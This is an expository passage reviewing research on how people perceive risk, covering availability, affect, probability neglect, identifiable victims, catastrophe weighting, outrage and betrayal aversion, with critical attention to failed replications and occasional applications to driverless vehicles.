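Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who doesn't know whether strokes or accidents kill more Americans, for example, may guess based on which deaths are easier to recall. This shortcut, called the availability heuristic, usually works because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

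In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied such judgements for 41 causes of death. In one experiment they told 39 people, most of them probably students, that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from the other 40 causes. The table compares some of the average estimates with the official statistics of the time.

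| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The participants had a fair idea of which causes of death were more common, but they underestimated the differences between them. Their estimates of deaths were almost 200 times too high for botulism and 28 times too low for heart disease. They also thought that accidents killed slightly more people than all diseases combined, when diseases killed 15 times as many.

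The estimates also showed a second pattern on top of this squeezing. Lichtenstein and colleagues drew a curve through the estimates to show the typical answer for a cause of death of any given frequency, and counted a cause as overestimated if it lay above the curve. By that standard, people overestimated tornadoes, floods and homicide, and underestimated asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease. Popular accounts often omit that these judgments are relative to the curve. Participants put homicides at less than half the true figure, but they underestimated strokes by far more.

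Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers were partly responsible. In 184 days of issues, the local paper in Eugene, Oregon, reported 278 deaths by homicide, 29 by suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide was more common than homicide. Warning people about publicity and vivid details made little difference. The researchers showed new participants badly wrong answers and asked for better ones. Among people who had read the warning, 53.8% of the new answers were improvements, compared with 52.4% among those who had not.

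The textbook claim that sensational news distorts people's estimates of how common different causes of death are has not replicated well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original American data together with a German and a Swiss study of largely the same causes, both of which Pachur co-wrote. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three countries. People's estimates showed the same bias only in the American data, and the combined evidence from the three studies favoured the absence of such a bias by about seven to one. The number of deaths people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates.

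This result is still consistent with availability, since people seem to rely on the examples that come to mind. They appear to trust examples from their own lives more than examples from the news, which is more sensible than the textbook version implies. The two later studies were small, with 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur notes that guessing how many people a hazard kills is a different task from judging how risky it is. The 41 causes also include no new technology. When a hazard has not harmed anybody a person knows, news reports may supply the only examples, but these studies don't test that.

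### What it feels like

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by one's overall good or bad feeling about it. Some of the evidence comes from surveys, in which people tend to rate vaccines and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking as the reverse. But actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because societies tend to ban whatever is both dangerous and useless.

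Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic offered an explanation based on feeling in 1994, which Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues developed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. But the 1994 data could also be explained without feeling. Someone asked to rate the risk of X-rays may subtract the benefits first and report how bad X-rays are on balance, which would produce the same pattern.

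Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to decide between these explanations. If feeling is the quicker way to reach a judgement, hurrying people should strengthen the inverse link, and the first experiment tested this. They had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, and gave about half of them 5.2 seconds per rating before the computer started beeping. After excluding two extreme items, cigarettes and solar power, they found that the average student's risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the other.

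This is weak evidence. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a lenient test that ignores differences in the unexpected direction. The time pressure was also mild, with hurried students taking about 4.4 seconds per rating and the others about 5.5. Comparing different students' ratings of the same item gave a bigger contrast, with average correlations of −0.37 and −0.12, but each correlation was based on fewer than 30 people.

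In a second, larger and more direct experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. One text on nuclear power stressed its good safety record and pointed out that Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health, while another used the same accident to illustrate the danger. After students read the reassuring version, their average rating of nuclear risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of nuclear power's benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had learned nothing new about those benefits.

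Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 Americans and Britons. The table shows how much each kind of text changed the rating it did not address.

| What the text said | Other rating | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
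| Benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. In the fourth case, learning that a technology was of little use lowered people's opinion of its benefits, as intended, but did not make it seem more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may stir more feeling than information about benefit, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very risky.

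The spillover from one rating to the other is therefore well supported, at least for information about risk. It is less certain that feeling causes it, because neither team showed that the text changed the rating by changing people's feelings. Some people may treat "risky" as another word for "bad" and "beneficial" as another word for "good". The subtraction explanation also remains possible, since people who report net benefit should report more of it after learning that the risk is small. Neither account, in its simple form, predicts the exception for low benefit.

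The affect heuristic predicts averages much better than it predicts individuals. In the original Oregon experiment, the texts changed the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating changed as predicted in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and changed in the opposite direction in 23%. Bad feelings don't reliably lead people to demand more safety, either. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants dreaded nuclear power far more than driving, but wanted the bigger safety improvement in driving.

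### What happens to the probability

Most theories of choice assume that people combine how bad each outcome would be with how likely it is. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that the emotion felt at the moment of decision can override that calculation. The image of a plane crash is about equally frightening whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million, so fear may hardly change with the odds. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the result, in which people react to how bad an outcome is with little regard for how likely it is.

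The best-known experiments are those of Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They started from prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between gambles. Instead of multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability p, the theory multiplies it by a decision weight, w(p):

worth of a gamble = w(p) × value of the outcome

People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The weight changes steeply near impossibility and near certainty, and slowly in between. Prospect theory uses the same weights for every kind of outcome, but Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the weight changes even more slowly in the middle range when the outcome arouses strong feeling.

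To test this, Sunstein and his Harvard colleague Richard Zeckhauser asked people to imagine an experiment that carried either some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock or some chance of losing $20. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* treats the shock as the strong-emotion case and the cash loss as the comparison. Participants said how much they would pay to avoid taking part, and the table gives the median answers.

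| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the probability rises from 1% to 99%, the expected harm grows 99-fold. The amount people would pay to avoid the cash loss grew 18-fold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock grew by less than half. They would pay more to avoid the shock than the loss when both were unlikely, but less when both were nearly certain.

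Suppose someone would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock. Going by expected harm, they should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and about a thousandth of a cent to avoid a one-in-a-million chance. If people would instead pay $7 however small the chance, a million people who each faced a one-in-a-million chance would together pay $7 million to prevent one shock. Safety engineers who cut a risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million would also get almost no credit, because people would feel better only if the risk were eliminated. These examples extrapolate well beyond the probabilities in the experiment, and some people would no doubt treat one in a million as zero.

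Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and varied both the size of the risk and how vividly he described the disease. When the description was vivid, a tenfold difference in the risk did not change what they would pay. According to *Fear Factor* (2011), in the magazine Reason, an emotional account of the horrors of cancer made students willing to pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk.

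The way students gave their answers weakens this evidence. According to Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011), they ticked an amount on a list that began with $0 and $25. Paying $25 to remove a one-in-a-million risk works out at $25 million for each cancer prevented. A student who thought $5 was a fair price had to choose between $0 and $25. Students also have limited money, so those who offer nearly all they can for a small risk cannot offer ten times more for a larger one.

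There have been few attempts to replicate Rottenstreich and Hsee's work, and the one large attempt did not find the same effect. In another of their experiments, they had asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, gave 7,218 people the same choice. This time 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's replication atlas, a public record of repeated studies, lists no other attempt to replicate the article.

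Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, so its result still stands, but little evidence supports it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser found something similar when they asked how much money people would want to accept a shock. The amount did not vary between a 1% chance of a shock and certainty. In both experiments, though, people only imagined the shock.

A rival explanation does not involve emotion. A 99% chance of losing $20 is easy to convert into a payment, because both are in dollars. A shock has no price, so people have to invent one. Each participant in the original experiment also saw only one probability, and "1%" is hard to judge without another figure to compare it with. The same people might have offered quite different amounts if they had priced both chances side by side. People probably do respond too little to a probability they see on its own, especially when the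 harm is hard to express in money, but it is much less certain that strong feeling is the cause.

Sunstein also applies the idea to public life, citing the reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and anthrax. According to Reason, he and Zeckhauser also suggest that the 30-year halt in reactor building was an overreaction to Three Mile Island. But utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident. Residents near the waste dumps may have thought harm was likely, perhaps because they distrusted officials who told them otherwise. They may also have been angry with whoever had left the waste. Either would produce a strong reaction even in someone paying full attention to the odds.

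## How people weigh one victim, many scattered deaths and one large accident

Expected harm depends on both the probability and the number of deaths, and 100 deaths count as exactly 100 times as bad as one. People don't seem to weigh deaths this way, and there are two opposite claims about how they do. One is that a single known child moves people more than thousands of anonymous ones, which would mean that concern barely grows with the number of victims. The other is that one accident that kills 100 people causes more alarm than 100 accidents that kill one person each, which would mean that concern grows faster than the number of deaths. Both claims are common in writing about risk, but later tests have weakened the case for both.

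### One known victim

The economist Thomas Schelling described how strongly people respond to a known victim in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, a 1968 essay on how governments should value programmes that prevent deaths. He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas, and predicted that a great many strangers would mail small donations. He expected hardly anyone to weep or donate if they read instead that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts would decline and a few more patients would die.

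The two cases in this thought experiment differ in much more than whether anyone knows the victim. The girl is a child who will certainly die soon without help, and the money goes straight to her. The tax is compulsory, and its effect on deaths is uncertain. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) considered four possible causes of the disparity, including the vividness of a known victim. In its two studies, the most important cause was the share of the people at risk whom help could save. The girl is a group of one, so paying for her operation saves the whole group, while preventing one death among a million hospital patients seems to achieve almost nothing.

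In other experiments, people gave more to a definite victim even when they learned nothing personal about the victim. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that laboratory participants gave more to people who lost money in a random draw if the draw had already taken place than if it was still to come. In a field study, donors gave more towards a house for a family that a charity had already chosen from a list than for a family it would choose later.

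Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, also varied the number of victims. They asked people to contribute to a costly treatment for either one sick child or eight, with the same total needed in both cases, and showed some of them a picture with names and ages. Identifying the victims raised contributions mainly when there was only one child. If sympathy for individuals added up, eight identified children should have drawn at least as much money as one.

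*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the most famous demonstration, which used real money. Participants were paid $5 for filling in a survey and then given an appeal from a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, gave an average of $2.83, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.17. Telling some participants about this discrepancy before asking for a gift cut the average for Rokia to $1.36 and left the average for the statistical victims almost unchanged, at $1.26. The gifts became more equal only because people gave less to Rokia. Small and colleagues did not call the larger gift a mistake, since there is no correct amount to give to a stranger.

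### What happened when others repeated the experiments

The 2007 experiment had a weakness similar to that of Schelling's example. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that the appeal for Rokia had a photograph, told a story, explained how a gift would help and concerned only a child. The statistical appeal was a list of bullet points that had no picture, did not explain what a gift would do and covered adults too. Hart and colleagues wrote two versions of the same story, one about Rokia and one about girls across Kenya, and gave them to 1,085 Americans. Which version people read made no detectable difference to their feelings or to how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. In an earlier experiment with 924 people, it had made no difference whether the appeal concerned one poor mother, five or millions.

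Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. This means a random person who saw an identified victim would give more than a random person who did not about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if identification had no effect. The effect was reliable mainly when the victim was a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for needing help, which is close to the case Schelling imagined.

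Even 0.05 may be too high. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments with a method that corrects for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than negative ones, and got 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises the method because it gives weight to a model in which the effect is exactly zero, which can bias the estimate of a real effect towards zero. But Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate the 2007 experiment and failed. Theirs is the only replication listed in FORRT's entry for *Sympathy and callousness*. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving, and the data were compatible with 0.3% at most. However, their participants only imagined donating, while those in the original experiment had real cash to give.

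The identifiable victim effect has also failed in tests outside the laboratory. René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam reviewed which findings about charitable giving replicate, and *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that this effect failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the result.

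A known victim may still change what people feel. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with almost 8,000 participants. Identifying details affected people's emotions but never raised the amount they said they would give, and in one study the amount fell. These donations were also hypothetical. If the result holds for real ones, a strong emotional response to a victim's photograph is poor evidence of what the public will do.

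The finding that people give little weight to the number of victims has held up better than the finding that a single identified victim attracts more help. When other researchers put Kogut and Ritov's scenario to 1,835 Americans, people offered about $3 of an imaginary $5 whether one child was dying or eight, with or without a picture. Many offered the full $5, which could hide some difference between the groups, but there was no sign that eight lives counted for eight times as much as one. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that larger groups of victims attract less help. Bekkers and colleagues warn that meta-analyses of published studies tend to exaggerate effects, so it is safer to conclude that the number of victims makes little difference than that larger numbers reduce help.

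Thinking about one person first can make people pay more attention to how many need help. Moche and colleagues asked Americans to imagine giving money for Christmas presents for 20 poor children. The average offer was $47, but it was $90 among people who had first said what they would give for one child.

### Numbing

Psychologists call this indifference psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. A candle lights up a dark room but makes no visible difference in sunshine. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues proposed that saving a given number of lives likewise seems less valuable when more lives are at risk. Their participants favored a plan to save 4,500 people by bringing clean water to a refugee camp more strongly when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000.

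In another experiment, participants decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. That works out to about $1,100 per life saved for the first disease and $100 for the second.

The experiments show a preference for saving a large share of the people at risk, as Jenni and Loewenstein also found, which is not quite the same as going numb. Someone might reasonably expect a research grant to achieve more when there are more patients to reach. Ziano and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 and found a less consistent pattern. A brain-scanning study at the University of Sussex fits the idea of numbing better. It found surprisingly muted responses to large numbers of lives at risk, according to UK Fundraising's *Brain study reveals what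 limits our compassion for large-scale and overseas crises*, though brain scans are only indirect evidence of how people vote or donate.

### From charity to technology

Nearly all of these experiments concern gifts to people in need. Unlike a donor, someone who reads that a driverless taxi has killed a named cyclist can't save the victim, isn't weighing the cost of a gift, and may have a company to be angry with. We therefore can't infer from these experiments whether naming the cyclist makes readers want the taxis off the road.

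Studies of political opinion are more relevant, and some found the opposite. Hart and colleagues describe research by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who found that Americans supported welfare policies less after a story about one poor person than after statistics on poverty. Hart had also found more support for climate policy after a news story about many threatened polar bears than after one about a single bear. One explanation, at least for poverty, is that people who read about an individual ask what that person did wrong. They might ask the same about a pedestrian who stepped out in front of a driverless car. Hart and colleagues found no effect on support for anti-poverty policies in either of their own experiments.

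There is also a little evidence about harm that people cause, rather than help they withhold. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, participants judged a military strike on an ISIS fighter that also hit a second person. They found bystanders' deaths more acceptable when they did not know who the bystanders were. The researchers asked another 93 people whether they thought the unidentified person was also a member of ISIS. If many did, identifying the victim mattered because it showed that the victim was innocent, which would matter much less for a child run over by a car.

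Identifying a victim may matter more because of what it lets other people do than because of the sympathy it creates. A reporter can interview the family of someone a machine killed, a lawyer can sue on the family's behalf, and a legislator can name a bill after the victim, even if readers feel no more for one person than for 80. None of the donation experiments tests these effects.

### One hundred deaths together or apart

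Engineers and risk analysts have often assumed the opposite of numbing, namely that deaths count for more when they happen together. The usual model gives an accident that kills N people a social cost of N raised to some power α (alpha):

social cost of an accident = N^α

A technology's total is the sum over all its accidents. The table compares one accident that kills 100 people with 100 accidents that kill one person each.

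| α | One accident with 100 deaths | 100 accidents with one death each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

The last column never changes, because 1 raised to any power is 1. When α is 1, every death counts equally. When α is 1.5, the large accident is ten times as bad as the scattered deaths, and when α is 0.5 it is only a tenth as bad. The exponent also determines how much each further death adds. When α is 0.5, the 101st death in an accident adds only 0.05 times as much as a single death on its own, which is how the model represents numbing. When α is 1.5, it adds about 15 times as much.

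Some regulators have built a high exponent into their rules. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants allows an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in ten million years. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times rarer, which corresponds roughly to an α of 2. The argument for such rules is that a disaster can do harm beyond the individual deaths, for example by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a whole village.

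In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney made an equally respectable argument for an α below 1. Suppose a dangerous job will either kill one particular worker for certain or expose two workers to independent 50% chances of death. The expected toll is one death either way, and most people would probably think it fairer to share the risk. But sharing it creates a one-in-four chance of two deaths, a one-in-two chance of one death and a one-in-four chance of none. Its average social cost is therefore ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2^α. The certain death has a cost of 1, so sharing the risk is better only if 2^α is less than 2, which means α must be below 1. A single exponent therefore cannot express both a wish to distribute risk fairly and a wish for special protection against disasters.

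In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) rejected all these models. They argued from several empirical studies that no function of the number of deaths can represent an accident's effect on society, because much of that effect depends on what people think the accident means for the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting disturbance outside the victims' families if everyone already knows how and how often trains crash. Three Mile Island is the clearest counterexample to the models. The accident killed nobody at the time, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so no choice of α can explain the response.

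Responding to an accident's signal potential can be a rational way to update beliefs, as an invented example shows. Suppose experts are 95% sure that a new kind of plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation, but allow a 5% chance that the true figure is once in 100 years. One accident happens in the first 100 years of operation, counted across all plants, and hurts no one. An accident this early is far more likely if the worse figure is true, so by Bayes' rule the probability of that figure rises from 5% to about 66%, and the expected rate of future accidents rises elevenfold. By contrast, one more fatal car crash in a country that has tens of thousands a year barely changes the estimated risk of driving.

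The number of deaths may still matter, because a large accident may be a stronger signal than a small one and people may also care about scale for its own sake. But in the early psychometric ratings, catastrophic potential predicted perceived risk much less well than dread did. Economists have asked people directly whether they want to pay more to prevent large accidents.

### What people would pay to prevent a disaster

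Governments that weigh safety against money need a value for preventing one death, and many derive it from what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers can then ask whether this value rises when the death is part of a disaster or happens in a way people dread.

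The British economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes did this for the London Underground, where a fire at King's Cross station had killed 31 people in 1987. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), they separated the size of an accident from its setting. People placed no appreciable premium on preventing deaths in one large accident rather than the same number in separate ones. But they valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more than preventing one on the road, largely because passengers have little control over their safety and someone else is responsible for it. This premium is much smaller than the tenfold one that an α of 1.5 produces for an accident with 100 deaths.

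Later British work by Chilton, Jones-Lee, Loomes and colleagues suggested that even the 50% was too high. *Public Perceptions of Risk and Preference-Based Values of Safety* (2002) found that people valued preventing deaths on the railways and in fires about as much as preventing deaths on the road. For railway deaths, this held even among people who answered after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of October 1999, which killed 31 people. One likely reason is that any dread of dying in a train crash or a public fire was offset by the knowledge that such a death is very unlikely and a preference for spending the money where more lives are at stake. That explanation is hard to reconcile with probability neglect, which predicts that people will ignore the odds of the deaths they dread.

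The American economist Kip Viscusi found a similar result in 2009. People valued preventing a death from terrorism about as highly as preventing one in traffic, and preventing a death in a natural disaster about half as highly. If large scale and dread reliably raised the value of a life, terrorism and natural disasters should both have ranked well above traffic. Among dreaded deaths, officials have most clearly treated cancer as special. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the value of preventing a cancer death at twice that of preventing a fatal accident, though it had little direct evidence for that multiple.

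The most direct test of the exponent comes from Switzerland, where some official guidelines give extra weight to large accidents. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010), Christoph Rheinberger had laypeople and hazard experts evaluate risks involving between one and 100 deaths. Neither group gave the larger accidents extra weight. The guidelines were therefore applying a weight that the public, when asked, did not seem to want.

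These surveys measure how people would divide a safety budget when they are calm and can see the trade-off, whereas people who hear about a disaster in the news aren't shown 100 scattered deaths to compare it with. A person can be far more shaken by one crash that kills 100 people and still think, on reflection, that preventing 100 separate deaths deserves as much money. The surveys also provide little evidence about the largest accidents. They mostly cover tens of deaths, or 100 at most, while people who fear a nuclear accident may be thinking of thousands of deaths, or a region that nobody can live in.

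## What turns harm into outrage: blame, betrayal and cold calculation

People placed a high value on safety on the London Underground partly because someone other than the passenger is responsible for it. When the person or firm responsible fails, people may feel outrage, which is anger at whoever they blame, as well as fear of the harm. They can also feel one without the other. Someone whose faulty heater nearly started a fire can throw it away and stop being afraid, but stay furious with the manufacturer for years.

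Fear and anger can push perceived risk in opposite directions. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) describes an experiment from the autumn of 2001, in which Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues prompted 973 Americans to feel either afraid or angry about the recent terrorist attacks. The angry group gave lower estimates of future risk than the frightened group. Anger tends to come with a sense of certainty and control, which may explain the difference. People who are furious about a technology therefore don't necessarily think it very dangerous, and a survey that measures only perceived risk could miss their anger.

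### Sandman's formula

Peter Sandman, an American consultant who advises companies and government agencies on public controversies, made outrage a standard term in risk communication with a formula he devised in the 1980s:

risk = hazard + outrage

"Hazard" in this formula means roughly expected harm, and "outrage" covers nearly everything else that makes people object. Sandman lists 12 main components of outrage. A risk provokes more of it if the risk is coerced, industrial, exotic, memorable, dreaded, catastrophic, hard to know about, controlled by others, unfair or morally wrong, and if the people managing it seem untrustworthy or unresponsive.

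This formula can't be calculated, because expected harm can be counted in deaths per year but outrage has no unit. Most of the list also repeats qualities from the psychometric scales, including dread, so Sandman's "outrage" contains a good deal of fear. The formula works better as a reminder to a manager facing an angry meeting that exposure levels are only part of the problem. The newest part of the list concerns how the people in charge behave. Studies that ask people to rate hazards can't easily test this, because courtesy and secrecy are traits of the people managing a hazard rather than of the hazard itself.

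### Three experiments with news stories

Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, used invented newspaper stories to test how an agency's behaviour affects people's perception of risk. They went door to door in New Jersey suburbs and gave residents a story about a local danger and the state agency dealing with it. In one version an official answered questions openly, and in the other the official was secretive or dismissive. The table shows how readers of each version rated the seriousness of the risk.

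| Story | Readers | Scale | Responsive agency | Unresponsive agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking barrels, moderate contrast | 86 | 1–6 | 4.18 | 4.59 |
| Waste incinerator, moderate contrast | the same 86 | 1–6 | 3.19 | 3.44 |
| Leaking barrels, extreme contrast | 156 | 1–6 | 2.65 | 4.96 |
| Chemical spill, intermediate contrast | 499 | 3–18 | 13.42 | 14.18 |

In the first experiment, neither difference in perceived seriousness was statistically significant, but the official's behaviour had a clear effect on anger. The share of readers who said they would feel angry about the barrels rose from 42.5% to 84.8%, while the share who would feel frightened rose from 37.5% to 52.2%. The sample was so small that the rise in fear could be due to chance. For the incinerator, anger rose from 19% to 50% and fear from 26% to 34%.

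The second experiment produced the large effect that supporters of the formula often cite. In the hostile version of its story, an official refused to name the chemicals because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and townspeople were furious. The technical information was not quite the same in the two versions, although Sandman and colleagues say it was identical. In the friendly version the official handed out a list of every chemical in the barrels, while in the hostile version their exact composition was "still unknown". Readers of the hostile version knew less about the danger and had a reason to suspect that the agency was hiding something, so their higher ratings may have been a sensible inference as much as an effect of anger.

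The third experiment, which had the best design, described a spill of perchloroethylene, a toxic solvent. It varied the amount of technical detail and the size of the hazard as well as the agency's responsiveness. An unresponsive agency raised perceived risk by about a quarter of a standard deviation but did not make readers noticeably more willing to spend $500 on testing their water. Extra technical detail had no effect. About a fifth of the readers saw a version in which the spill was roughly 100,000 times worse, based on its toxicity, the likely exposure and the number of people exposed. They rated the situation as slightly more serious but were no more worried.

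Sandman and colleagues conclude from these results that outrage affects perceived risk more than the hazard does. The experiment shows more convincingly that readers made little use of the figures. Each reader saw only one version, with no other spill to compare it with, and people face the same difficulty when they price a 1% chance of a shock by itself. The agency's behaviour also had only a small effect, accounting for just under 1% of the variation in perceived risk in an analysis that included all the measured variables except readers' own opinions of the agency and of the story's detail. The researchers suspect that a real dispute lasting months would stir more outrage than a page of text, which is plausible but untested here.

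### Harm by action and harm by omission

People often blame someone more for causing a harm than for allowing an equal or larger one, a tendency called omission bias. In an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, John wants a rival, Ivan, to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in the other Ivan chooses it before John can speak. Ten of 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended it, and none thought his silence was worse. The other 23 saw no difference, so the bias is far from universal, even in an example designed to reveal it.

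Ritov and Baron, in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), applied the idea to a medical choice. They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill ten in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Going by expected harm, they should have accepted any rate below ten per 10,000, but most answers were well below nine. A parent whose limit is five would refuse a vaccine that kills six in 10,000, even though the flu would kill ten.

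People were more reluctant to vaccinate when the deaths caused by the vaccine were all in a "risk group", even though the overall death rate was the same and no test could show which children were in the group. A parent may feel that somebody should have been able to identify those children. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov add that people always judged an action that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that did. When the outcome was the better one, this difference shrank or reversed.

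Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether these experiments show a general preference for doing nothing. Parents may expect to regret one choice more than the other, and some may disbelieve the numbers. There is some evidence of disbelief in a mail survey on whooping-cough vaccine, answered by 103 readers of a magazine that had published both sides of the debate. Those who refused the vaccine were more likely to believe that vaccinating was the more dangerous choice. For parents who believed this, refusing was consistent with minimising expected harm, though they may have been wrong about the facts.

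The vaccine problem has the same structure as the hypothetical case in which an automated driving system prevented 80 deaths in a region and caused ten new ones. The ten deaths result from something the system's maker did, whereas someone who delayed the system would only have failed to prevent the 80.

### Betrayal by a safety device

Harm may be especially upsetting when it comes from something meant to protect people. In *Betrayal Aversion: When Agents of Protection Become Agents of Harm* (2003), Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars with different airbags. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the impact and a further 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag itself. In every 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers would die in the first car and 101 in the second. Most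 people still chose the first, accepting 99 more deaths to avoid the one caused by the airbag. The ABA Journal's *'Betrayal Effect' Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds* reports the same preference in the pair's later work.

Later experiments suggest that emotion accounts for part of this choice. Gershoff and Koehler (2011), in *Safety First?*, found that more people took the safer option when they saw positive images, when they chose for someone else, or when the device failed to act instead of causing harm directly. Showing the risks in a picture also led more people to choose it, but this result has a less emotional explanation, since a picture makes it easier to see that 1.01% is about half of 2%. Some of the original participants may have focused on the words "killed by the airbag" and not added up the risks.

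Economists have found a related effect in games played for money. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that people were less willing to take a gamble that depended on another player's trustworthiness than one that depended on chance, even with the same odds and payoffs. *What you don't know won't hurt you* kept the chance of betrayal fixed and varied whether players could find out about a betrayal. The possibility of finding out had a substantial effect, so people seem to be avoiding the experience of betrayal as well as the loss. An airbag does not choose to betray anyone, so if people react to it as they do to a dishonest partner, their anger is presumably directed at the manufacturer or at a broken promise of safety.

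Sunstein treats the airbag choice as a mistake produced by a moral rule of thumb. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) disagree in *betrayal aversion is reasonable*. One defence is that people have to rely on guards, doctors and safety equipment they can't inspect, and a society that treated betrayal like any other risk might get more of it. That is a good reason to punish a manufacturer severely, but a much weaker reason for a driver to choose the car in which he is twice as likely to die.

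### A culprit people can identify

People also need a target for their outrage. In *The Devil You Know* (2005), Small and Loewenstein studied wrongdoers with a method they had earlier used to study victims. Participants in a laboratory game could pay to punish a player who had behaved selfishly. They were angrier and punished more severely if a draw had already picked the player than if the draw was still to come, even though they learned nothing about the player in either case.

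This could help explain why harm that can be blamed on one party causes so much anger. Thousands of drivers, planners and carmakers each contribute a little to a country's road deaths, but when a driverless taxi crashes, people can blame the company whose name is on its side. The experiment measured only small payments between anonymous players, so it is weak evidence about what leads to a boycott or a new law.

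### A company that prices lives

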